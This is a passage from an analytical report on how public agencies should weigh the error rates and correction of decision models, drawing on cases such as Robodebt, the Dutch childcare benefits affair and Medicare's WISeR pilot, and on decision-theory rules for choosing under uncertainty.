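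| Step | Share who complete it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of the decision | 80% | 800 |
| Understand its basis | 50% | 400 |
| Challenge it | 40% | 160 |
| Get it reversed in time | 60% | 96 |
| Receive compensation | 70% | 67 |

Every rate in the table is at least 40 per cent, but 93 of every 100 errors are never fully corrected. Even if every step worked 90 per cent of the time, only 59 errors in 100 would be corrected. The agency receives 160 challenges and may conclude from this that its model makes few mistakes.

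Improving the weakest step usually helps most. If the agency doubled the share of people who challenge the decision, and they won as often as before, 134 people would be compensated instead of 67. Compensating everyone who wins would raise the number only to 96.

Some errors take fewer steps to correct. If a corrected grant arrives a week late in June, there may be nothing to compensate. An agency that finds its own mistake can reverse it without waiting for a complaint.

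### What the Swedish letters explained

Ingrid, the Swedish jobseeker whom the tool assigned to look for work alone, would have had trouble with the second step. *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, a study of the employment service's decision letters, reports that the agency sent written refusals of Prepare and Match only on request. If she had asked for one, the letter would have described her as "near to" the job market and listed the usual four factors, without giving their values or explaining how they affected the decision.

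The study gives an example of how such a list can mislead. A 50-year-old has been out of work for two weeks and has an estimated 40 per cent chance of finding a job. The tool classes this person as too near to the job market for coaching because they have been unemployed for such a short time. Their age lowered the estimated chance, so it counted in favour of coaching, but the letter lists age among the factors behind the refusal. A jobseeker who wanted to object would probably argue about their age instead of the short time they had been out of work.

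The list was also unreliable because the agency ranked most of the factors with LIME, which can give different explanations for the same prediction. LIME builds a much simpler model that approximates the real one for cases like the person's. The agency told caseworkers not to edit the text, so they could not correct it.

Neither the letters nor the agency's website mentioned the thresholds. If the agency refused a jobseeker because it had moved a threshold, she would read only about her own circumstances.

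A letter from another Swedish agency, which handles sickness and disability benefits, is much easier to challenge. It explained that the agency was reducing a person's disability compensation because she had worked 24 hours a week, more than half time, for over three months. She could reply that the hours were wrong, or that working them had made her ill. The study suggests that the employment service could similarly tell a jobseeker, for example, that her need for support is 4 out of 10 and that the programme takes people from 3 to 7. That would be easy to try, but the study analysed wording and did not test whether clearer letters lead more people to win a better decision.

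### Medicare's approvals pilot

Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for people who are over 65 or disabled, began a pilot called WISeR in six states in January 2026. Doctors there need advance approval, known as prior authorisation, if they want assurance that Medicare will pay for any of 13 services the government considers prone to fraud or misuse. Private companies use AI to help assess the requests.

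Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours to a clinic each quarter for a spinal injection. On a trip in February, he learned that he now needed approval first. The approval came, and he returned about a month later for the injection, having driven ten hours in total. The approval could not undo the wasted trip or the wait.

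In other cases, patients and doctors did not receive a decision. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* describes letters that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, sent to the companies in the first three months. The New Jersey company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters. In Washington State, doctors complained of letters that were blank or incomplete.

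The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained these letters and other records by suing CMS. One request went unanswered for 83 days, according to EFF, and two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Nobody has published what share of those refusals broke Medicare's rules, so they may have been right or wrong.

CMS argues that the pilot has strong protections. Its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says that a clinician must review every refusal, that doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and discuss it with another clinician, and that urgent requests get an answer within two days. The company bears the cost of each resubmission. CMS also audits the companies and, according to its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, does not pay them for a refusal that a doctor or patient later gets overturned.

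These protections are better than those the Swedish jobseekers had, but they work mainly for people who persist. The National Law Review explains that a formal appeal is available only after the doctor has provided the service and Medicare has denied the claim. A patient who can't risk the bill goes without treatment, so there is no claim to appeal. The only remedy then is for the doctor's office to resubmit the request, if it can find the time.

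The payment rules make this gap more serious. CMS pays the companies a share of the money their refusals save. If a company wrongly refuses a request and the doctor gives up, the company keeps its share unless an audit catches the mistake. EFF found that poor quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 per cent, although CMS can also withhold payment or expel a company.

None of this shows that the AI made bad recommendations. The companies mostly blamed a rushed start, and the Arizona company said its technical problems had not affected clinical review. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* also traces some delays to online portals and mismatched billing. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care, and CMS began demanding fixes within weeks. But in April, hospitals in Washington State told their trade association that approval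 alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. Hospitals benefit from fewer checks, so their figures need confirmation. If the figures are right, delays in that state continued after the launch.

### When one fault causes many errors

An appeals system that copes with ordinary mistakes can fail when a model produces many at once. Consider two models that each make 100,000 decisions a year. One makes scattered errors in 6 per cent of cases, so about 6,000 decisions are wrong every year. The other has an error rate of 3 per cent in nine years out of ten, and 33 per cent in the tenth, when a fault affects a large share of its decisions. Its average is the same:

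0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 33% = 6%

Suppose the agency can handle 8,000 appeals a year. If everyone with a wrong decision appealed, it could correct all 6,000 scattered errors. But in the other model's bad year, 33,000 decisions are wrong, and at least 25,000 of them would still be uncorrected at the end of the year. In each later year, 3,000 new errors would leave room for 5,000 old ones, so the last people in the queue would wait five years. An agency that had tested this model in a good year would have measured an error rate of 3 per cent and thought it made half as many errors as the first model.

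However, an agency that finds a shared error can fix it everywhere at once. Suppose a single fault caused 30,000 of the 33,000 errors. If the agency kept the data behind each decision, it can repair the model, run it again and identify those 30,000 people without waiting for any of them to appeal. Fogliato and colleagues recalculated the Allegheny hotline's scores in a similar way. Scattered errors have many causes, and someone has to find each one separately.

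Much therefore depends on how soon the agency notices the fault. In the heating-grant example, only 16 per cent of people with a wrong decision challenge it, which produces 480 justified challenges in a good year and 5,280 in the bad one. That elevenfold rise is a clear warning if someone is counting appeals by cause. An office that settles each appeal separately could correct a few thousand cases and never look for the fault behind them.

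### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australia's government made that mistake with Robodebt, a scheme meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Mortgage Business reports that the government used it to raise A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a later government put the number of victims at more than 500,000.

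The scheme automatically compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their annual income in tax records. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records did not show when she earned it. Where the system had no better information, it divided the annual figure evenly across the year.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. Robodebt's averaging gives her A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she seems to have hidden A$13,000. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) includes extracts from the official inquiry showing that staff had previously reviewed only about 20,000 cases a year by hand. Robodebt could send out far more demands, and people had to disprove them, sometimes with payslips from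 years before.

The fault lay in law and policy, not in a predictive model. The computer divided by 26 correctly, but a Royal Commission found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules in the Social Security Act, according to a summary by APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the minister says that early legal advice had warned of the conflict with the law. LSJ, an Australian law journal, reports that the Cabinet proposal disclosed neither the use of averaging nor the legal obstacles to it.

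Some people did get as far as a ruling. From 2016, a tribunal that hears appeals against government decisions repeatedly questioned the legal basis for averaging, but the department treated the rulings as if they concerned only the people who had appealed. The Canberra Times quotes the Commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and went on averaging. The department did not appeal to the tribunal's higher level, where the cases would have become public. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted she had never read an important 2017 ruling that the debts were not legally enforceable.

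The government abandoned the scheme only after a Federal Court case in late 2019. In 2020 it decided to cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. Because these debts shared the same error, one decision could correct them all, but that decision came about four years after the tribunal began to rule against averaging.

Compensation took even longer. An earlier settlement provided A$112 million. In June 2026, the Federal Court approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Brown, in *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, reports that the money was due before the end of 2026, so someone who received a demand in 2016 may have waited ten years. SBS News puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion,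 well above the debts it raised. The payments also cannot reverse the harm to people who, SBS News reports, went without food or died by suicide as a result of the scheme.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which would help one person's successful appeal benefit everyone with the same problem. It recommended that the welfare agency identify tribunal rulings that raise significant legal issues and bring them to senior officials, and that the tribunal publish such rulings. It also recommended that the agency generally stop collecting a debt while a person disputes it, which would give appeals more time to correct errors before people lose money.

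Compensation can also require people to come forward again. In October 2026, in a separate matter, the Australian government invited more than 50,000 people to apply for compensation over unlawful benefit suspensions, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026). Some may have moved or may not want to deal with the agency again.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

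In the Netherlands, a model did help cause the harm. The tax authority used a self-learning system to score childcare benefit applications by risk. *Designing for Responsibility* (Sattlegger, Van Den Hoven and Bharosa, 2022) reports that the system's several dozen indicators included income, citizenship and the distance between a family's home and the nursery. The scores led to unfounded fraud investigations. Families had to repay tens of thousands of euros over trivial errors such as a missing signature.

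The model influenced which families officials investigated, but law and policy determined how much they had to repay. The tax authority applied the rules as all or nothing, so a parent who had received €12,000 and couldn't account for €200 of childcare costs could have to repay the full €12,000. Under that rule, families would still have been ruined if the model had found missing signatures perfectly, and different families would have been ruined if officials had chosen files at random. A milder rule would have made each flag far less damaging, though it would not have excused using citizenship to decide whom to suspect.

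In Robodebt, the Australian tribunal often sided with people who appealed, but the department carried on anyway. In the Netherlands, the highest administrative court itself upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, so a parent could understand the demand, appeal in time and still lose. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee criticized the courts and lawmakers as well as the tax authority.

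Explaining decisions was also a problem. Sattlegger and colleagues argue that an official who depends on an opaque system for reasons has no independent grounds for overruling it. Such an official can also tell a parent little about why the authority picked her file.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal harmed tens of thousands of families, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. By then, some parents had lost custody of their children. Compensation can repay a family's debts but cannot undo the years that parents and children spent apart.

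### Decisions that affect other people's places

The heating-grant agency can correct an error by paying one applicant without taking money from another. Some decisions can't be corrected one applicant at a time because they allocate a fixed number of places, as in the Danish admissions system, where each programme ranks its applicants.

Suppose a university ranks applicants for 100 places on a degree course, and a data fault lowers the grades of everyone from one school. As a result, the university rejects ten applicants it should have admitted and gives their places to ten others. By the time it finds the fault in October, those ten students have moved to the city and started the course. The university can't give a rejected applicant her place without removing a student who did nothing wrong.

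The university could add ten places, offer ten for the following year or pay compensation. Extra places may be practical in a lecture hall but not in a laboratory with 100 benches. Deferred places delay the applicants by a year and, unless the course grows, leave fewer places for next year's applicants.

In a central system, an error can affect more applicants. An applicant who wrongly misses her first choice may take a place on her second, which pushes somebody else down to a course they ranked lower. The agency would have to rerun all the rankings to find out who should have gone where. Finding the error before sending offers takes much less work, and the agency could do this by, for example, publishing provisional results and allowing a week for objections.

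### Whether the agency can work without the model

An agency that discovers a serious fault in a model may want to withdraw the model during repairs. Whether it can depends on how it used the time the model saved.

Suppose an agency handles 100,000 applications a year. Each takes a caseworker an hour without the model and 15 minutes with it. At 1,600 working hours a year, the agency needs 63 caseworkers without the model and 16 with it. If it has cut its staff to 16, they can decide only 25,600 applications a year without the model, which leaves 74,400 applicants waiting. The head of the agency has the authority to switch the model off, but she may keep using it even though she knows it is wrong in 33 per cent of cases, because she has too few caseworkers to replace it.

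The agency therefore needs a fallback before it reduces its staff. It could approve every application and check some later, suspend decisions that take something away from people, or use a simpler rule, such as the four-question decision tree that Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues tested on German jobseekers. The best choice depends on which mistakes are easiest to undo. Suspending Robodebt would have delayed the collection of some genuine debts, but the department could have gone back to checking cases by hand. If an agency suspended decisions on a heating grant in January, however, people would go without heating.

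Innovaccer, the Medicare pilot's company for Ohio, warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished. The company planned to approve every request until the software worked, according to EFF's records. This was a reasonable fallback because Medicare had previously paid for most of these services without advance approval, so the main drawback was that the pilot would not yet prevent wasteful treatment.

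CMS had other fallbacks. Doctors could send requests through Medicare's regular claims contractors, or treat the patient without approval and let the company review the claim before payment. But even a fallback that approves every request is of little use to doctors if the approval doesn't reach them, and some doctors using the Ohio system complained in March of long delays. One reported waiting more than six weeks for the tracking number that accompanies a decision.

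An agency can test its fallback by switching the model off in one office for a week. If the office completes only a quarter of its usual decisions, the agency can estimate how many more staff it would need before withdrawing the model everywhere.

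## Calculating how much influence to give

An agency can compare ways of using its model if it has rough figures for the model's error rate and the share of errors that people correct. It also has to decide how much harm each type of error does, since sending an inspector to a clean kitchen does less harm than leaving a dirty one open.

### When to act on a probability

Suppose the restaurant office's model estimates the probability, p, that a kitchen has a serious breach. Let c_FP be the cost of a false positive (a wasted visit) and c_FN the cost of a false negative (a missed breach). A visit is worthwhile when the expected cost of staying away, p × c_FN, is greater than the expected cost of going, (1 − p) × c_FP. Rearranged, the condition is

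p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a missed breach is four times as bad as a wasted visit, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. The office should then inspect a kitchen with a 25 per cent chance of a breach, even though it is probably clean. Elkan derives this threshold in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) and gives a similar example, where it can make sense to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. The formula assumes that the office has enough inspectors for every kitchen above the threshold. If it has too few, it has to raise the threshold.

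A threshold also implies a view about how much harm each kind of error does. In 2022 the Swedish tool recommended intensive support for most new jobseekers who scored below 0.2 for finding work. If the score had been a true probability, people on the borderline would have had an 80 per cent chance of not finding work. That threshold makes sense only if giving needless support does four times as much harm as missing someone who needs it, since 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. The agency chose the number partly to fit its budget, so it may not believe this. But a manager who thinks missing someone is worse has a reason to ask for a different threshold.

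Elkan notes that costs can be wasted time or the severity of an illness as well as money. An agency has to measure them all from the same baseline, which is easy to get wrong. For example, the costs supplied with one German credit dataset are 1 for turning away a customer who would have repaid and 0 for turning away one who would have defaulted, although the bank has the same amount of money in both cases.

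The restaurant office would make a similar mistake if it ignored the cost of inspecting dirty kitchens. Suppose every visit costs £100 and, if the kitchen is dirty, prevents a breach that would cost £500. A wasted visit then costs £100 more than staying away, and a missed breach costs £400 more than a visit, so the threshold is 100 / (100 + 400), or 0.2. If the office used £500 for the missed breach, the threshold would be about 0.17, and it would visit some kitchens that weren't worth inspecting.

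The right threshold can vary from case to case. In Elkan's card example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. It loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2 per cent of the amount if it approves a legitimate one. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15 per cent, but a $1,000 payment if the chance is above about 4 per cent. A benefits agency could likewise check large payments at a lower probability of fraud than small ones.

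### The loss per decision

With a threshold, an agency knows when to act on a probability, but not whether the model or an official should have the final say. To choose between them, it can compare the average loss per decision:

L = e[m·a + (1 − m)·b] + k

Here e is the error rate and m is the share of errors that somebody corrects. A corrected error costs a, an uncorrected error costs b, and handling each case costs k.

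A hypothetical agency decides 100,000 disability grant applications a year. An error costs £200 if it is corrected, mostly in delay and extra work, and £2,000 if it is not. The agency could rely on staff alone, have a model advise them or let the model decide. The model did well in tests, but it may have a fault that the tests missed. In the table, "faulty" means the model has such a fault and "sound" means it does not.

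| | Error rate (e) | Errors corrected (m) | Handling cost (k) | Loss if sound | Loss if faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 12% | 50% | £60 | £192.00 | £192.00 |
| Model advises | 8% if sound, 13% if faulty | 45% | £50 | £145.20 | £204.70 |
| Model decides | 6% if sound, 18% if faulty | 30% | £10 | £97.60 | £272.80 |

When staff decide alone, half of the errors cost £200 and half cost £2,000, an average of £1,100. At an error rate of 12 per cent, errors cost £132 per decision, and handling adds £60, for a total of £192. The share of errors corrected falls as the model's influence grows, because fewer applicants deal with an official who might notice the error.

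Letting the model decide costs about half as much as having staff decide alone if the model is sound, but it is the most expensive option if the model is faulty. A real agency would have to consider a range of possible error rates instead of two, but it would face the same problem.

### Choosing without knowing whether the model is faulty

One way to choose is to estimate the chance of a fault and pick the option with the lowest expected loss, meaning the average of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities. If the chance of a fault is 30 per cent, the expected loss from letting the model decide is

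0.7 × £97.60 + 0.3 × £272.80 = £150.16

The expected loss is £163.05 if the model advises and £192 with staff alone, so the agency should let the model decide.

The best-known defence of this approach is Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). Savage argued that anyone whose ranking of all their options meets certain consistency conditions acts as if they had a probability for every uncertain event. The probability can be personal, so an agency does not need a record of how often similar models have failed. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, replies that decision-makers often have no credible basis for such a probability. He criticises policy analysis for "incredible certitude", meaning exact predictions based on limited data and unsupported assumptions. A figure of 30 per cent chosen without evidence would be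 an example.

The agency can avoid much of this difficulty by working out which probabilities would change its choice. If q is the chance of a fault, the expected loss is

- £192 with staff alone
- £145.20 + £59.50q if the model advises
- £97.60 + £175.20q if the model decides.

Letting the model decide is best when q is below about 0.41, having it advise is best when q is between about 0.41 and 0.79, and leaving the decision to staff alone is best when q is higher. Officials who disagree about whether the chance of a fault is 10 or 35 per cent don't need to settle their disagreement, because letting the model decide is best in either case.

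They may have more reason to argue about the cost of a lasting error. If that cost is above about £2,860, rather than £2,000, advice has the lowest expected loss even if the chance of a fault is 30 per cent. Few agencies could rule out a cost that high when someone wrongly loses a disability grant.

#### The worst-case rule

An agency can also choose without using probabilities. Under the worst-case rule, it picks the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. That loss is £192 with staff alone, £204.70 if the model advises and £272.80 if the model decides, so the agency uses staff alone.

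The statistician Abraham Wald made this rule central to his general theory of decisions. In the slides *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, Manski quotes Wald's view that the rule is generally reasonable when the probabilities don't exist or the decision-maker doesn't know them.

Savage called the rule "ultra-pessimistic" because it can lead people to ignore evidence. He gives the example of a man who wonders whether his ladder is defective. A new ladder costs 1 unit. He gains 1 unit by using the old one if it is sound, and loses 10 if it breaks. Under the worst-case rule he throws the old ladder away, however many tests suggest it is sound.

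The disability agency could make the same mistake. Suppose a free test always passes a sound model and catches 99 per cent of faulty ones. The agency could let the model decide if it passes and rely on staff if it fails. Its loss per case would be £97.60 with a sound model. With a faulty model, its expected loss would be about £192.81, because the test has a 1 per cent chance of missing the fault. Under the worst-case rule, the agency would still rely on staff alone, at a loss of £192. It would give up a possible saving of £94.40 per case to avoid a possible extra loss of 81p.

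The rule is more useful for narrower questions, such as how badly staff might respond to a model's advice. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) discusses an employment service whose leaders choose an algorithm to serve a goal such as lower unemployment. Caseworkers then change some of its recommendations, perhaps because they have other aims or don't know what the leaders want. The leaders could choose the algorithm that performs best under the least helpful changes the caseworkers might make.

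For example, if the disability agency let staff change at most 5 per cent of a sound model's decisions, the 6 per cent error rate could become anything from 1 to 11 per cent. With the other figures for advice unchanged, the loss would be between £61.90 and £180.90, and even the larger loss would be smaller than with staff alone.

#### The regret rule

Regret is the loss from the option an agency chose minus the loss from the best option it could have chosen had it known whether the model was faulty. Under the regret rule, or minimax regret, the agency chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

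| | Regret if sound | Regret if faulty | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | £94.40 | £0 | £94.40 |
| Model advises | £47.60 | £12.70 | £47.60 |
| Model decides | £0 | £80.80 | £80.80 |

Under this rule, the agency should have the model advise. Savage devised the rule as an alternative to Wald's worst-case rule, and Manski defends it for decisions where nobody can give credible probabilities. It accounts for both the harm from using a sound model too little and the harm from using a faulty one too much, whereas Wald's rule ignores what the agency gives up by being cautious. In the test example, the agency would use the test, since the largest regret from doing so would be only 81p.

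Savage made only modest claims for the rule. He thought it most acceptable when the largest regret under the recommended option was small compared with the possible regret under the alternatives, because someone who followed it could then tell a critic that the choice could not have been far wrong. The disability agency's case is only moderately good by that standard, because £47.60 is more than half of £80.80. In the preface to the 1972 edition, Savage listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

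One weakness of the rule is that it ignores probabilities even when an agency has good evidence about them. If similar models had been faulty only 1 per cent of the time, the agency would still choose advice, which would have an expected cost of about £46 more per case than letting the model decide.

Adding an option can also change the choice between the existing ones, as the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out. Suppose a vendor offers the agency a second model that uses the same records, so both models are faulty in the same circumstances. If the second model decides alone, its error rate is 1 per cent when sound and 25 per cent when faulty, which gives losses of £24.60 and £375. The agency rejects it because its largest regret is £183. But the offer raises the largest regret from having the original model advise to £120.60, while the largest regret from letting it decide stays at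 £80.80. The agency should now let the original model decide, although nothing about that model has changed. Savage compared this to telling a butcher that, since he has geese, you will have duck instead of chicken. He accepted the objection but replied that nobody claims the rule finds the best option, only that it is sometimes a practical rule of thumb.

The regret rule can also lead an agency to divide its cases between two options. Manski argues that this avoids relying entirely on one of them. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that, when either option might be better, dividing cases at random reduces the largest regret compared with using one option for everyone. If the disability agency let the model decide a random 30 per cent of cases and had it advise on the rest, its largest regret would fall from £47.60 to about £33. The agency could also compare the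 two groups. But some applicants would object to having chance determine whether an official considers their case.

Savage adapted the regret rule for groups whose members agree about costs but not about probabilities. Suppose the agency's head of IT puts the chance of a fault at 10 per cent and its chief auditor puts it at 80 per cent. The head of IT would let the model decide, and expects advice to cost £36 more per case. The auditor prefers staff alone, and expects the extra cost per case to be less than £1 with advice and £46 if the model decides. Advice is the compromise because neither expects it to cost more than £36 above their preferred option. As Savage acknowledged, this method is undemocratic, since one dissenter has as much influence as any number of colleagues who agree. It also gives people a reason to exaggerate their views.

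An agency with any evidence about faults should start with expected loss and check how far the probability of a fault would have to move to change the answer. If the plausible probabilities lie on both sides of a switching point, the regret rule is a reasonable fallback. The worst-case rule is hard to defend as the sole basis for the choice, but an agency should still know its worst-case loss because it may have to budget for it.

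### What better correction is worth

The agency may be able to improve an option so much that it doesn't need to choose between these rules. Suppose it writes clearer refusal letters, phones applicants who haven't replied and hires more appeals staff, and people then correct 60 per cent of the errors the model makes when it decides alone, instead of 30 per cent. The loss falls to £65.20 if the model is sound and £175.60 if it is faulty, before counting the cost of these improvements.

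Letting the model decide is now better than both alternatives whether or not the model is faulty. Decision theorists say such an option dominates the others, and Manski notes that they agree that dominated options should be rejected. All three rules therefore lead to the same choice, and the agency doesn't need to estimate the chance of a fault.

The agency could spend up to £16.40 more per case on correction (£192 − £175.60) before a faulty model did worse than staff alone. For 100,000 cases, that is £1.64 million a year. If the model is sound, the agency's loss after spending the whole amount would be £81.60 per case, still far below the £192 for staff alone.

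Ignoring the cost of improvements, the agency would need to correct only about 55 per cent of errors for a faulty model to match staff alone. It could instead get the same result by cutting the faulty model's error rate from 18 per cent to about 12.5 per cent, but that is difficult when the agency doesn't know what the fault is or whether there is one.

The calculation assumes that the agency can still correct 60 per cent of errors when there are three times as many of them. That means correcting 3,600 of the 6,000 errors a sound model makes each year, but 10,800 of the 18,000 a faulty one makes. If the agency's appeals office can handle only 5,000 corrections a year, it will correct just 28 per cent of the faulty model's errors, and the loss will be £280 per case. Once the agency has paid for the improvements, it will be worse off than before it made them. Even if the extra capacity were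 free, the agency would need to be able to make about 9,900 corrections a year to do as well as staff working without the model. It could reach that number more easily if it could correct a shared error in many cases at once.

### Waiting before a step that is hard to reverse

If the disability agency lets the model decide and dismisses its caseworkers, it can't easily return to relying on staff alone the following year. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines a similar problem in developing natural environments and shows that the case for postponing an irreversible step is stronger when the decision-maker can expect to learn more about its consequences.

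Suppose the chance of a fault is 30 per cent, the agency is planning for six years, and a study will show by the end of the first year whether the model is faulty. Letting the model decide immediately has an expected loss of £150.16 per case each year, or about £901 over six years. If the agency instead relies on staff for the first year, it loses £192 per case, but it can then let the model decide only if the study finds that it is sound. Its expected loss in each later year is

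0.7 × £97.60 + 0.3 × £192 = £125.92

The six-year total is about £822, so waiting saves £79.

An analyst who forgot about the study would have recommended acting immediately. Without the study's result, the agency would spend a year on the more expensive option and then let the model decide anyway, for a total of about £943. The difference between £943 and £822, about £121, is the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

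Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that a positive quasi-option value doesn't always make waiting the better choice. If the agency were planning for only two years, it would lose about £318 by waiting and £300 by acting immediately. Fisher and Hanemann also warn against adding quasi-option value to a calculation that already accounts for what the decision-maker will learn, because that would count it twice.

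The agency can keep its caseworkers and use the model as an adviser while it waits. This lowers its expected loss in the first year from £192 to £163.05, and the six-year total to about £793. Even over two years, the total is £289, which is less than the cost of letting the model decide immediately.

How much the agency should use the model during this period depends partly on what the agency needs to learn. Fisher and Hanemann compare information that arrives whether or not a project goes ahead with information that only the project can produce. Biologists can study the medicinal properties of plants without anyone clearing the land, but an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. The need to learn is then a reason to do some drilling.

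An agency can often estimate a model's error rate by running it in the background and auditing a sample of its outputs. But it needs a trial to learn how staff will respond to the model's advice, or how many people will appeal against its refusals. The trial should be no larger than necessary. Fisher and Hanemann note that the best amount of early development depends on how quickly the information from it diminishes. If the agency would learn nearly as much from a trial in five offices as from one in fifty, it has little reason to start with fifty.

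### The cost of supervising more decisions

Once an agency has a model, using it for more decisions can look almost free. Robohub's *To err is algorithm* (2017) argues that organisations have to weigh the value of more algorithmic decisions against the cost of supervising them. Algorithms make errors even when their data are unbiased, so an algorithm is worth using without supervision only if

accuracy / error rate > penalty for a wrong decision / reward for a correct one

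If the penalty is nine times the reward, the algorithm has to be right more than 90 per cent of the time. A supervisor can make a less accurate algorithm worthwhile, since each error the supervisor fixes avoids the penalty and gains the reward. Supervision pays when

(R + P) × e × s > c

Here R is the reward, P is the penalty, e is the error rate, s is the share of decisions a supervisor checks and c is the cost of supervision per decision. Supervision is therefore worth more when the algorithm is less accurate. The same is true for the disability agency. It saves £1,800 with each extra correction, so raising the share of errors corrected from 30 to 60 per cent is worth £32.40 per case with a sound model and £97.20 with a faulty one. The essay recommends keeping people involved even when errors cost little, partly because they can report a sudden fall in accuracy.

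Supervision becomes a larger part of the wage bill as the number of decisions grows. A data scientist's improvement to an algorithm can apply to millions of decisions, while a supervisor has to check them one at a time. The essay cites Facebook's plan to hire 3,000 people to moderate content, equal to almost a fifth of its workforce at the time. Accuracy may also decline as the algorithm is applied to stranger cases and more people try to game it. The organisation should stop expanding the algorithm's use when one more decision would add as much cost as value.

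An agency can miss that point if it looks only at averages. Suppose 60,000 of the disability agency's cases are renewals, where a sound model is wrong 2 per cent of the time, and 40,000 are first claims, where it is wrong 12 per cent of the time. The average error rate is still 6 per cent, and the average loss from letting the model decide is still £97.60. But the loss is £39.20 for a renewal and £185.20 for a first claim. If the loss when staff decide alone is £192 for either kind of case, letting the model decide first claims saves only £6.80 per claim. That saving would disappear if each first claim cost an extra £7 to handle, perhaps to deal with people who have learned which answers improve their chances with the model.

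The argument has two weak points. The essay assumes that accuracy eventually falls, though a model can also improve as it gets more data. The supervision formula also assumes that people recognise every error they check and never overturn a correct decision, but the bail judges and Swedish caseworkers clearly did neither. The essay acknowledges that human error reduces the value of supervision, and mentions extra layers of algorithmic checking as one response. Such checks are much more capable now than in 2017, but a second model trained on the same faulty records may miss the same errors.

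### What the formula leaves out

The loss L is an average, so it does not show who bears the loss. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 applicants have conditions that make it hard for them to read letters or use a phone. A sound model that decides alone makes errors in 15 per cent of their cases and 5 per cent of everyone else's. Only 10 per cent of the errors in their cases are corrected, compared with about 37 per cent for other applicants. The average loss is still £97.60 per case, but it is £283 for this group and £77 for everyone else. If the loss with staff deciding alone would have been £192 per case in both groups, letting the model decide about halves the average loss but raises it by £91 per case for the people least able to complain.

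They may also suffer more from each error. The Robohub essay notes that the expected penalty rises if errors fall more often on vulnerable people, who are hurt more by them, and if those errors are harder to detect. If a lasting error costs this group £6,000 instead of £2,000, their loss rises to £823 per case. An agency can calculate L separately for each group, but it must still decide how much loss for one group it will accept in return for savings for another.

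The agency and its applicants also bear different parts of the loss. Suppose the agency pays the handling cost and applicants bear the whole cost of errors. Compared with staff alone, letting the model decide saves the agency £50 per case whether or not the model is faulty. Applicants gain £44.40 per case if the model is sound and lose £130.80 if it is faulty. At a 30 per cent chance of a fault, they are £8.16 per case worse off on average, even though this option has the lowest expected loss overall. If the model advised instead, they would be about £19 per case better off than with staff alone. An agency that combines its own savings with its applicants' losses can therefore choose an option that makes applicants worse off. It should at least show applicants the two amounts separately.

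Rights and dignity are harder to include in L. If the agency correctly refuses a woman's application without giving her reasons or letting her explain her circumstances, her case adds only the handling cost to L. Yet she may have a legal right to reasons and a hearing, and she may find it degrading that nobody listened to her before deciding whether she could afford help at home. Using citizenship to decide whom to investigate, as the Dutch tax authority did, could even reduce L if it made the model slightly more accurate, but it would still be unfair to the families it singled out.

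An agency could put a price on these wrongs, but people who believe they have a right to a hearing usually don't think savings elsewhere can make up for losing it. The agency can instead rule out any option that violates a right, then compare the losses from those that remain. For example, if applicants for the disability grant have a right to a decision by an official, the agency can't let the model decide. At a 30 per cent chance of a fault, it should have the model advise instead.

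## Giving a model influence over some cases and not others

An agency can give a model more influence over some cases than others. In the disability grant example, a sound model was wrong in 2 per cent of renewals and 12 per cent of first claims. The agency could let the model decide the 60,000 renewals and leave the 40,000 first claims to staff. If the model is sound, the average loss is then £100.32 per case, compared with £97.60 if the model decides everything. If a fault triples the model's error rate for both kinds of claim, the average loss is £135.36 instead of £272.80. Dividing the cases this way therefore adds less than £3 per case to the loss if the model is sound and saves about £137 per case if it has this fault. In both situations, the loss is lower than the £192 per case when staff decide everything.

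That result assumes that the agency knows beforehand which cases are easy, and that a fault in the model would not mainly affect those cases.

### Letting the model approve but not refuse

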